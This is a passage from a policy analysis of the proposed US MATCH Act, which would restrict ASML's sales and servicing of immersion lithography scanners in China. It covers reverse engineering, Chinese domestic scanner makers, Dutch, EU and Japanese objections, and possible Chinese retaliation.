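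It could do so only by taking machines from other fabs, and memory makers might lose the most. CXMT is on course for about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, and its newer memory also depends on immersion multipatterning. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that an abrupt end to ASML's sales or servicing would reduce output at CXMT and YMTC and raise memory prices outside China as well. A servicing ban could therefore limit AI chip production by reducing the supply of high-bandwidth memory, already the main constraint, before it reduced the supply of processors. CXMT could lessen this effect by cutting production of ordinary memory first.

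CNAS also argues that repairing old ASML scanners would take China's few top lithography engineers away from developing new Chinese scanners. This argument does not depend on the one-year forecast.

### Could China learn from abandoned machines?

@lithos_graphein expects those repairs to have the opposite effect. If ASML stopped servicing its scanners, Shanghai Aishengna, a new state-owned scanner maker, could take over the work and copy the machines part by part. It could also collect the machine data that ASML now keeps to itself and, with access to 350 working scanners, learn to use the data to improve its own designs, as ASML does. @lithos_graphein calls this an "irreversible catastrophe" for Washington, because China could eventually expand advanced chipmaking without any Western technology.

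The same essay argues for continuing to sell some scanners because a Chinese start-up would struggle to get its own machines into advanced fabs for as long as Chinese fabs could buy from ASML. The engineer thinks Nikon's immersion machines are as good as ASML's, yet even Nikon cannot get them into advanced fabs. On this view, the controls do not need to work quickly, since the chips that China makes with its present machines will become obsolete anyway.

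Much of this danger exists already. Chinese fabs own their scanners, and some are fitting second-hand parts to them without ASML's help. CNAS argues that Chinese engineers learn from current sales and servicing. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. lawmakers demand sales ban on chipmaking tools to China*, a group of American lawmakers similarly believes that a continuing supply of parts lets Chinese firms both repair their tools and reverse engineer the parts. A ban would mainly change the incentives. A fab that handed its scanner to a Chinese rival of ASML today would presumably risk losing ASML's support, but after a ban it would have no support to lose.

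Building a lithography machine also takes much more than having one to study. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) argue in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* that a smuggled EUV scanner could help China learn about components faster and reveal some design choices, but could not give it the experience of making thousands of interdependent processes work together, or ASML's relationships with its suppliers. The same reasoning applies to immersion scanners, although they are simpler than EUV scanners and so easier to build.

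Gilli and colleagues count maintenance skills among the things that access to a machine cannot transfer. That weakens the argument that China would copy the scanners and strengthens the argument that a servicing ban would hurt it. The CNAS forecast and the @lithos_graphein warning conflict with each other. If Chinese engineers could not maintain the scanners, the fleet would shrink and they would learn less, because their data would come from badly adjusted machines. Engineers who could maintain them would learn a great deal, but then the ban would do little to reduce China's chip output.

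The machine data are the hardest part to judge from outside. Chinese engineers would have to extract them from ASML's software and then work out what the readings meant, presumably without the design models that ASML's engineers use. That might take years, but 350 machines would give them plenty of data to work with.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, also raised the concern about copying. He said in October that the MATCH Act could lead Chinese firms to illegally copy Western technology faster, according to Nieuws.nl's *ASML kritisch op Amerikaans exportverbod* (2026). A ChinaTalk article that draws on interviews with people in government and the chip industry expresses less concern about Chinese substitutes for scanners. It suggests that if ASML's machines did become inoperable, advanced chipmaking in China might be finished for some years.

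### Would a ban speed up Chinese lithography?

Dassen also told reporters in October that the act would speed up China's development of competing technology (Zhang 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, citing Reuters). ASML has an obvious interest in saying so, but two CSIS papers give outside evidence, which is conflicting.

Allen shows that China wanted to replace foreign tools long before the controls. A government roadmap of September 2015 called for Chinese immersion scanners before 2025 and EUV scanners before 2030. Allen also finds no simple link between controls and progress. China came to dominate solar cells, and the equipment for making them, without any US export controls. Chinese toolmakers' research spending grew very fast both before and after the controls, though growth has slowed somewhat since 2021.

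Allen accepts that the controls made Chinese leaders and companies more interested in domestic tools. But later rounds of controls also cut Chinese toolmakers off from foreign components and expertise.

Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell give the controls much more credit for China's progress. In CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* (2026), they report that Chinese suppliers' share of the country's equipment market rose from 25 percent in 2024 to 35 percent in 2025. Beijing had pressed companies for decades to buy Chinese products, with disappointing results, because foreign ones were better. The controls gave companies their own reason to buy Chinese, because they feared losing their foreign suppliers.

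Little of that rise came from lithography. Shivakumar and colleagues single out etching and thin-film deposition, where Chinese firms now supply 40 percent of the market. They think the gains were probably in tools for older chips. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026), using figures from China's semiconductor industry association, puts the Chinese share in lithography at just 18 percent. Most of that is machines for older chips and for packaging.

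The contrast fits both papers. Washington restricted American etching and deposition tools early, while ASML could still sell many of its immersion scanners, so Chinese fabs had more reason to try local etchers than local scanners. But scanners are also much harder to build, and the figures don't show how much each cause contributed. A ban on immersion scanners would give fabs more reason to try local ones, but it wouldn't make them easier to build.

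ASML argues that the "ship has sailed". CNAS replies that Beijing will pursue its own scanners whatever Washington does, and that losing access to foreign tools would slow it down. The first claim is convincing. Since the end of 2025, new Chinese fab capacity has had to get at least half of its equipment from domestic suppliers, so Chinese scanner makers will have customers with or without a US ban. But a ban could still affect how fast fabs adopt their machines. Testing an unproven scanner uses up a fab's time and wafers, and a fab that can still buy from ASML has less reason to do it.

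Chinese manufacturers have so far built only a handful of machines, all prototypes or early deliveries. The state-owned manufacturer SMEE has worked on scanners for many years, and Yuliangsheng is a start-up with links to Huawei. Aishengna, founded in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) in capital, has absorbed engineering teams from both.

| Maker | Machine | Status |
|---|---|---|
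| SMEE | SSA600, without immersion, 90 nm-class | SMEE's most advanced product on sale |
| SMEE | SSA/800, immersion, 28 nm-class | Announced in 2023, never deployed |
| Yuliangsheng | Immersion, similar to an ASML model of 2008 | In tests at SMIC since September 2025 |
| Aishengna | Immersion, 28 nm-class in one exposure | About 5 planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027 |

These reports come mostly from unnamed sources, and Aishengna's throughput and overlay are unknown. Van Gerven notes that SMEE has also claimed to be mass-producing an immersion scanner for 10 nm chips, but the Korean report of that claim gave no specifications. Aishengna's first machines will go to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT for testing, which could take a long time. *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026) quotes Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, who considers it very difficult to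 make such a machine run around the clock for a whole year. Even if all 20 scanners planned for 2027 worked well, replacing the 350 from ASML at that rate would take more than 17 years.

Many critical components of the Chinese scanners still come from Japan, and supplier delays have limited this year's output to about five scanners. Chinese companies supply less than 1 percent of the resist for immersion scanners, and Tokyo Electron has about 90 percent of the world market for coating and developing machines. If Japan joined it, a ban that covered parts and materials as well as complete scanners would therefore slow Aishengna in the short run.

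Forecasts of when China will build its own immersion scanners differ widely. The bank UBS expects China to manufacture them in high volume within two to five years, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the first commercially viable Chinese scanner for 7 nm-class chips between 2032 and 2038, with a median of 2035. Both could be right, because a scanner can sell in large numbers for 28 nm chips without being accurate enough for the multipatterning that 7 nm-class chips require. If the later forecast is closer to correct, a servicing ban would have most of a decade to take effect before China could fully replace its fleet.

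### Servicing without upgrades

Governments could also let ASML keep the machines running but forbid it to improve them, as they already do to some extent. ASML may do basic maintenance in China, but the rules restrict upgrades that would raise a scanner's performance by more than a small amount. Former ASML chief executive Peter Wennink has said that the company can service most of its tools in China, but not with export-controlled American spare parts.

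In August 2024 the Dutch government planned not to renew ASML's licences to maintain its best immersion machines in China and supply spare parts for them after the end of that year, according to *ASML faces more restrictions in China* (van Gerven, 2024). The government was still allowing servicing and repair in April 2026. The MATCH Act compromise reported in December would let American officials decide which servicing to allow.

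Licensed servicing would keep ASML's engineers in the fabs and its machine data out of Chinese hands, which answers most of the @lithos_graphein objection. Washington could also threaten to withdraw the licences later, which it could not do after a full ban. But the machines already in China would keep making advanced chips, and the American Enterprise Institute fears that servicing could let them do so indefinitely.

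A rule that allowed repairs but banned upgrades would also be hard to enforce. A new wafer stage may restore a worn scanner's original accuracy or improve on it, and independent engineers can fit one without asking ASML. Officials could instead license servicing fab by fab, refusing it where SMIC makes advanced chips and allowing it at plants that make older types. This would leave far fewer scanners without ASML's servicing than a full ban would, but SMIC could swap them for well-maintained machines from its other plants unless ASML had to report where each machine was.

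## Would the allies go along, and how could China retaliate?

ASML and Tokyo Electron would almost certainly obey a ban that the United States imposed through its own export law, because neither can build its machines without American technology. Their governments are harder to predict. The Dutch government loudly opposes the MATCH Act and has EU support, but the last time the United States claimed authority over Dutch scanners, the Dutch later adopted much the same rule. China's most effective response would be to withhold rare earths, and much of the damage would fall on European and Japanese manufacturers outside the chip industry.

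### Why the Dutch object

The Dutch government accepts restrictions on ASML. It has kept EUV scanners out of China since 2019 and requires Dutch export licences for the more advanced immersion models. But it objects to the United States using American law to control exports from the Netherlands, and to replacing targeted Dutch licences with a ban on a whole country. In May, trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma wrote to parliament that each country is responsible for its own export controls.

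The Dutch government has tried to look like a reliable partner while fighting the MATCH Act. On 23 June Sjoerdsma signed up to Pax Silica, a US-led alliance that aims to make chip and AI supply chains less dependent on China, but he was in Washington mainly to lobby against the bill. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, reports that the cabinet hoped to convince Congress that the existing restrictions on ASML were enough. The Dutch had attended the alliance's launch in December 2025 but held off signing until the European Commission signed too.

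*Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that Sjoerdsma also met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress. NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) describes the minister as mainly irritated after the talks. Days earlier, ASML had denied an American accusation, for which no one has published evidence, that one of its most advanced machines had reached China.

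By 26 November the tone was sharper. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that Sjoerdsma told parliament the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the bill could leave ASML unable to do business in China at all. He added that the cabinet was preparing for the bill to pass. His warning about ASML fits the strictest drafts better than the compromise reported a week later.

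Prime Minister Rob Jetten gave another reason the next day, saying that Europe must guard its position in chip machines, one of the few technologies for which both the Americans and the Chinese depend on it. The cabinet wants Congress to detach the MATCH Act from the defence bill, because it sees no chance that Congress will reject the defence bill (Nieuws.nl's *Jetten wil ASML bespreken met Trump op G20 in Miami* (2026)). Jetten called the act "extremely unwise" around a technology summit with France on 2 December (People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026)), and two days later he announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026)).

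He also plans to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in mid-December. Congress may have settled the text by then, so their discussion might focus more on how strictly the administration would apply it.

### How far Brussels would go

Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch on 30 November. Several ministers raised the bill with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined their meeting by video. Germany has its own stake through Zeiss and Trumpf, and Zeiss has warned that the American measures could disrupt chip supply chains.

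The EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said afterwards that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". According to Xinhua, he also said that European controls were effective and that there was no leakage. Even if that is true, it does not answer the main American complaint. The House Select Committee on the CCP was concerned about how many machines Chinese buyers could obtain legally, and did not accuse ASML of smuggling.

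The disagreement is partly about aims. The EU told Washington that it shares the goal of common security, according to dpa-AFX's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026). But Reiners argues in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Center for European Policy Analysis, 2026) that European governments have no interest in undermining China's AI sector, and that Europe even benefits when Chinese models compete with American ones. Europe's recent turn against Beijing is about industrial overcapacity and dependence on Chinese supplies. Reiners thinks a deal is possible if EU countries follow through on reducing that dependence, but warns that coercion would strengthen anti-American politicians in Europe.

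The EU could resist with its anti-coercion law, which has been in force since the end of 2023 and allows trade measures against a country that uses economic pressure to change European policy. Using it against the United States would be drastic, and Sefcovic has instead offered closer coordination through dialogue.

### Japan's position

The Japanese government, Tokyo Electron and Nikon have figured much less in the public argument over the bill, so the government's view is hard to judge, though its past conduct suggests caution. When Japan introduced its controls in 2023, the trade ministry avoided naming China as the target. In September 2024, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had threatened severe economic retaliation if Japan further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Toyota reportedly feared losing access to critical minerals.

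Relations have since become much worse, for reasons that have little to do with chips. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan's military could intervene if China used force against Taiwan. In June 2026 China added 20 Japanese organisations to its export control list and put 20 more on a watch list, after an earlier round in February, according to the state-run Global Times (Liu, Ding and Xing, 2026, *China includes 20 Japanese entities on watch list*). The June additions to the export control list include defence research centres, and the watch list includes companies such as Terra Drone.

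A measure in September affected the chip industry more directly. Importers of Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas that fabs use to deposit thin films of silicon, must now pay Chinese customs a deposit of up to 99.2 percent. Beijing calls this a provisional anti-dumping measure. *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports* (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026) notes that Japan is the leading producer of the ultrapure grade that chipmakers need. Chinese fabs would therefore presumably bear some of the cost.

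These measures could make Japan more or less willing to join a ban. Japan depends on the United States for its defence, especially in a quarrel over Taiwan, and has already suffered some of the retaliation it might have hoped to avoid by staying out. But China still supplies minerals that Japanese industry needs, and a government already in one dispute with Beijing may not want another.

### What the toolmakers would lose

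China provided about a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, and the company expects about 20 percent in 2026. The share is falling without any new ban, partly because sales elsewhere are growing quickly. ASML's third-quarter revenue reached a record €11.7 billion, and its net profit more than doubled from a year earlier to €5 billion.

Estimates of what the bill would cost ASML depend on whether they count only servicing or all sales to China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), which draws on the newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad, gives $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year for servicing and up to $9 billion for all Chinese sales. Servicing alone is worth only 2 or 3 percent of ASML's revenue. The higher figure is close to everything the company sells in China, which is a fifth of its revenue, or about €9.4 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. The actual loss would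 probably be smaller, because ASML could still sell some non-immersion machines to companies that the bill does not list.

Tokyo Electron depends on China even more. Chinese customers provided roughly 40 percent of its revenue in the year to March 2025, or about ¥1 trillion. The bill names five Chinese companies and would stop Tokyo Electron from supplying its tools to them. The immersion ban would matter much less to Nikon, because it sells so few immersion machines.

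Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA together earned about $19 billion in China in 2025, roughly twice the highest estimate of what ASML could lose. They object to controls that apply only to American companies. If Lam may not sell an etching tool to a Chinese fab but Tokyo Electron may, the fab still gets its tool, while Lam loses revenue that pays for research. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chip companies, has made a similar argument since October 2022, when it asked Washington to work with other governments so that American companies could compete on equal terms.

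American toolmakers therefore have reason to support the bill's principle but oppose some of its contents. Stricter rules for Tokyo Electron would stop it from taking their orders. But the bill would also shut the Americans out of more Chinese plants, including older-chip plants at the five listed companies, and it would not bring back customers they have already lost. Chinese suppliers, already strong in etching and thin-film deposition, would probably take many of the orders that American and Japanese companies had to give up.

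Their interests therefore suggest they would want the bill changed to put more pressure on allies and set narrower limits on sales to older fabs. The House substitute moved in that direction with a clause protecting American companies. This account of their interests is an inference from what the companies earn and from the SIA's older statements. The association's support for allied controls in general does not show what it thinks of a countrywide ban.

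John Moolenaar, chairman of the House China committee, thinks ASML's Chinese revenue is temporary anyway. He told Het Financieele Dagblad that Beijing would use the machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market. Beijing's purchasing rule for new fabs suggests he is right about its intention, but Chinese scanner makers have little to sell so far, and ASML could expect many more years of Chinese revenue.

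### What Beijing could do

China's public statements about the bill have been general. Chow reports that in July its embassy in Washington said "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains served no one's interest. Past disputes give a better idea of how China might retaliate.

| Date | Chinese measure | Preceding event | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | New Dutch scanner rule | The Dutch rule took effect as planned |
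| December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | New US chip controls a day earlier | Washington kept its controls |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets | US tariffs | Some European car suppliers halted production lines |
| October 2025 | Ban on exports of Nexperia's Chinese-made chips | Dutch intervention at Nexperia | The Hague suspended its order in November |
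| October 2025 | Much wider rare-earth rules | US extension of the Entity List to subsidiaries | Both sides suspended their measures for a year |

China's early measures did not change allied policy. In 2025 China won more concessions because it restricted goods that factories needed within weeks and could not easily buy elsewhere. Washington even suspended the export-control rule that applied Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones.

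The truce over the wider rare-earth rules was to run until 10 November 2026. It did not cover the licensing requirement of April 2025, so Chinese officials have a quieter way to apply pressure whether or not the truce continues. They can leave applications unanswered without announcing any retaliation. Reiners points out that the 2025 controls also hurt European companies, although Beijing was responding to the United States. ASML itself could suffer, because the motors in a scanner's wafer stage use strong magnets.

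The chipmaker Nexperia shows how a dispute with the Netherlands might develop. It has its headquarters in Nijmegen, a Chinese owner and a large packaging plant in Dongguan. In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order that let it block the company's decisions, because it feared that the Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. China then stopped exports from the plant, and carmakers around the world ran short of cheap, basic chips. The Dutch government suspended the order after China began to allow shipments again. The fight inside the company continued, and in February 2026 an Amsterdam court ordered an investigation into Nexperia's management and kept the chief executive suspended.

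Gore-Langton compares the Nexperia shortage to what could happen if ASML stopped servicing machines in China and a large part of world chip production came to a standstill. The comparison probably exaggerates how quickly production would stop, because Nexperia's exports stopped at once, whereas scanners without ASML's help would lose accuracy over months or years. China could produce a Nexperia-style shortage much faster by restricting exports of finished chips.

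Beijing could also punish individual companies. In 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products from Micron, an American memory maker. In October 2025 it added TechInsights, a company that takes apart and analyzes Huawei's chips, to its unreliable entity list. Beijing has a reason to spare ASML as long as Chinese fabs want its engineers and spare parts, but it would have much less reason to do so if ASML had to withdraw completely.

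IO+ reports that China adopted decrees in 2026 that threaten foreign companies with heavy penalties for breaking contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML has contracts to service machines in China, so obeying an American ban could mean breaking Chinese rules, and Chinese courts could act against its staff and warehouses there. A US licence to continue servicing would remove much of this conflict, but the conflict would remain at any fab for which the US refused one.

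Reiners expects that Beijing might punish the Netherlands if Washington forced ASML to end servicing, to discourage other countries from following the Americans too closely. That risk gives the Dutch government a reason to prefer an American order to its own ban, since it could then tell Beijing that it had no choice. But relying on an American order conflicts with the Dutch demand to decide such matters at home.

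### Would American pressure work?

The bill's sponsors expect allies to adopt matching controls to avoid the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR). There is strong evidence that companies would obey the rule. In 2020, Washington used it to stop foreign chipmakers from producing Huawei's designs. TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei in May and ended shipments in September, although Huawei had provided about 14 percent of TSMC's revenue the year before. Taiwan's government did not have to adopt a similar law for TSMC to comply.

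The United States can also use the rule to persuade governments that already share its aim. In February 2022 it applied the rule to exports to Russia but exempted countries that introduced similar controls. South Korea was not on the first list of exempt countries, but it announced stricter controls and won an exemption within about two weeks. However, allied governments wanted to punish Russia for invading Ukraine, and few of their companies earned as much in Russia as ASML does in China.

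The nearest precedent is the Dutch response after the United States claimed jurisdiction over the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i in October 2023. Within a year, the Dutch government introduced its own licence requirement for both models. Because it resented American authority, it took over the control rather than abolishing it. The MATCH Act would let allies replace American controls with their own in the same way.

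But the 2023 rule was aimed only at advanced fabs, and the Dutch accepted that aim. The new bill would also cut off fabs that make ordinary chips. The Dutch have been less willing to follow on servicing, which they still allowed in April 2026.

European governments have defied such pressure before. In June 1982 the Reagan administration extended American export controls to European companies that were making equipment with US technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany told their companies to honour the contracts, and Washington dropped the controls in November. The EU had less success in 2018, when it forbade European companies to comply with renewed US sanctions on Iran. Large companies such as the French oil group Total left Iran anyway, because they depended on the American market and banks.

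ASML's position is more like Total's, because it depends on light sources from San Diego and sells machines to American chipmakers. The Dutch government could refuse to pass a matching ban, but it could hardly force ASML to ship a scanner that would expose the company to American penalties. In theory Europe could make a strong counter-threat to withhold ASML's machines, because American companies cannot make their best chips without them. Critics quoted by IO+ complain that The Hague has never used this leverage. Using it would also hurt ASML and its other customers.

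ASML could try to remove the American parts from its scanners. Thales Alenia Space did something similar after the United States tightened controls on satellites in 1999, designing satellites without controlled American components so that Chinese rockets could launch them. This would be much harder for scanners. The only obvious replacement for the San Diego light sources comes from Gigaphoton, a Japanese company whose government would be under the same pressure. Scanners are also full of chips, almost any of which could bring them under the FDPR. A redesign might take many years and still fail to escape American jurisdiction. However, the threat does give ASML and its suppliers a reason to buy fewer American parts for future designs, which would gradually weaken Washington's leverage.

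Coercion would probably work less well for measures that require the allies' active help. Washington can forbid ASML to sell a machine, but it needs Dutch and Japanese officials to inspect exports, trace spare parts and watch the trade in second-hand equipment. Those officials could do only the minimum. Controls on Japanese photoresist and scanner components also depend largely on Tokyo's cooperation.

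Reiners expects the White House to have discretion over how aggressively it applies the act, and thinks it might not enforce the toughest provisions because Trump wants good relations with Xi Jinping. Allies who believed that would have little reason to pass unpopular laws within 150 days. They might wait to see whether the US enforced those provisions, which would give Chinese fabs longer to stockpile.
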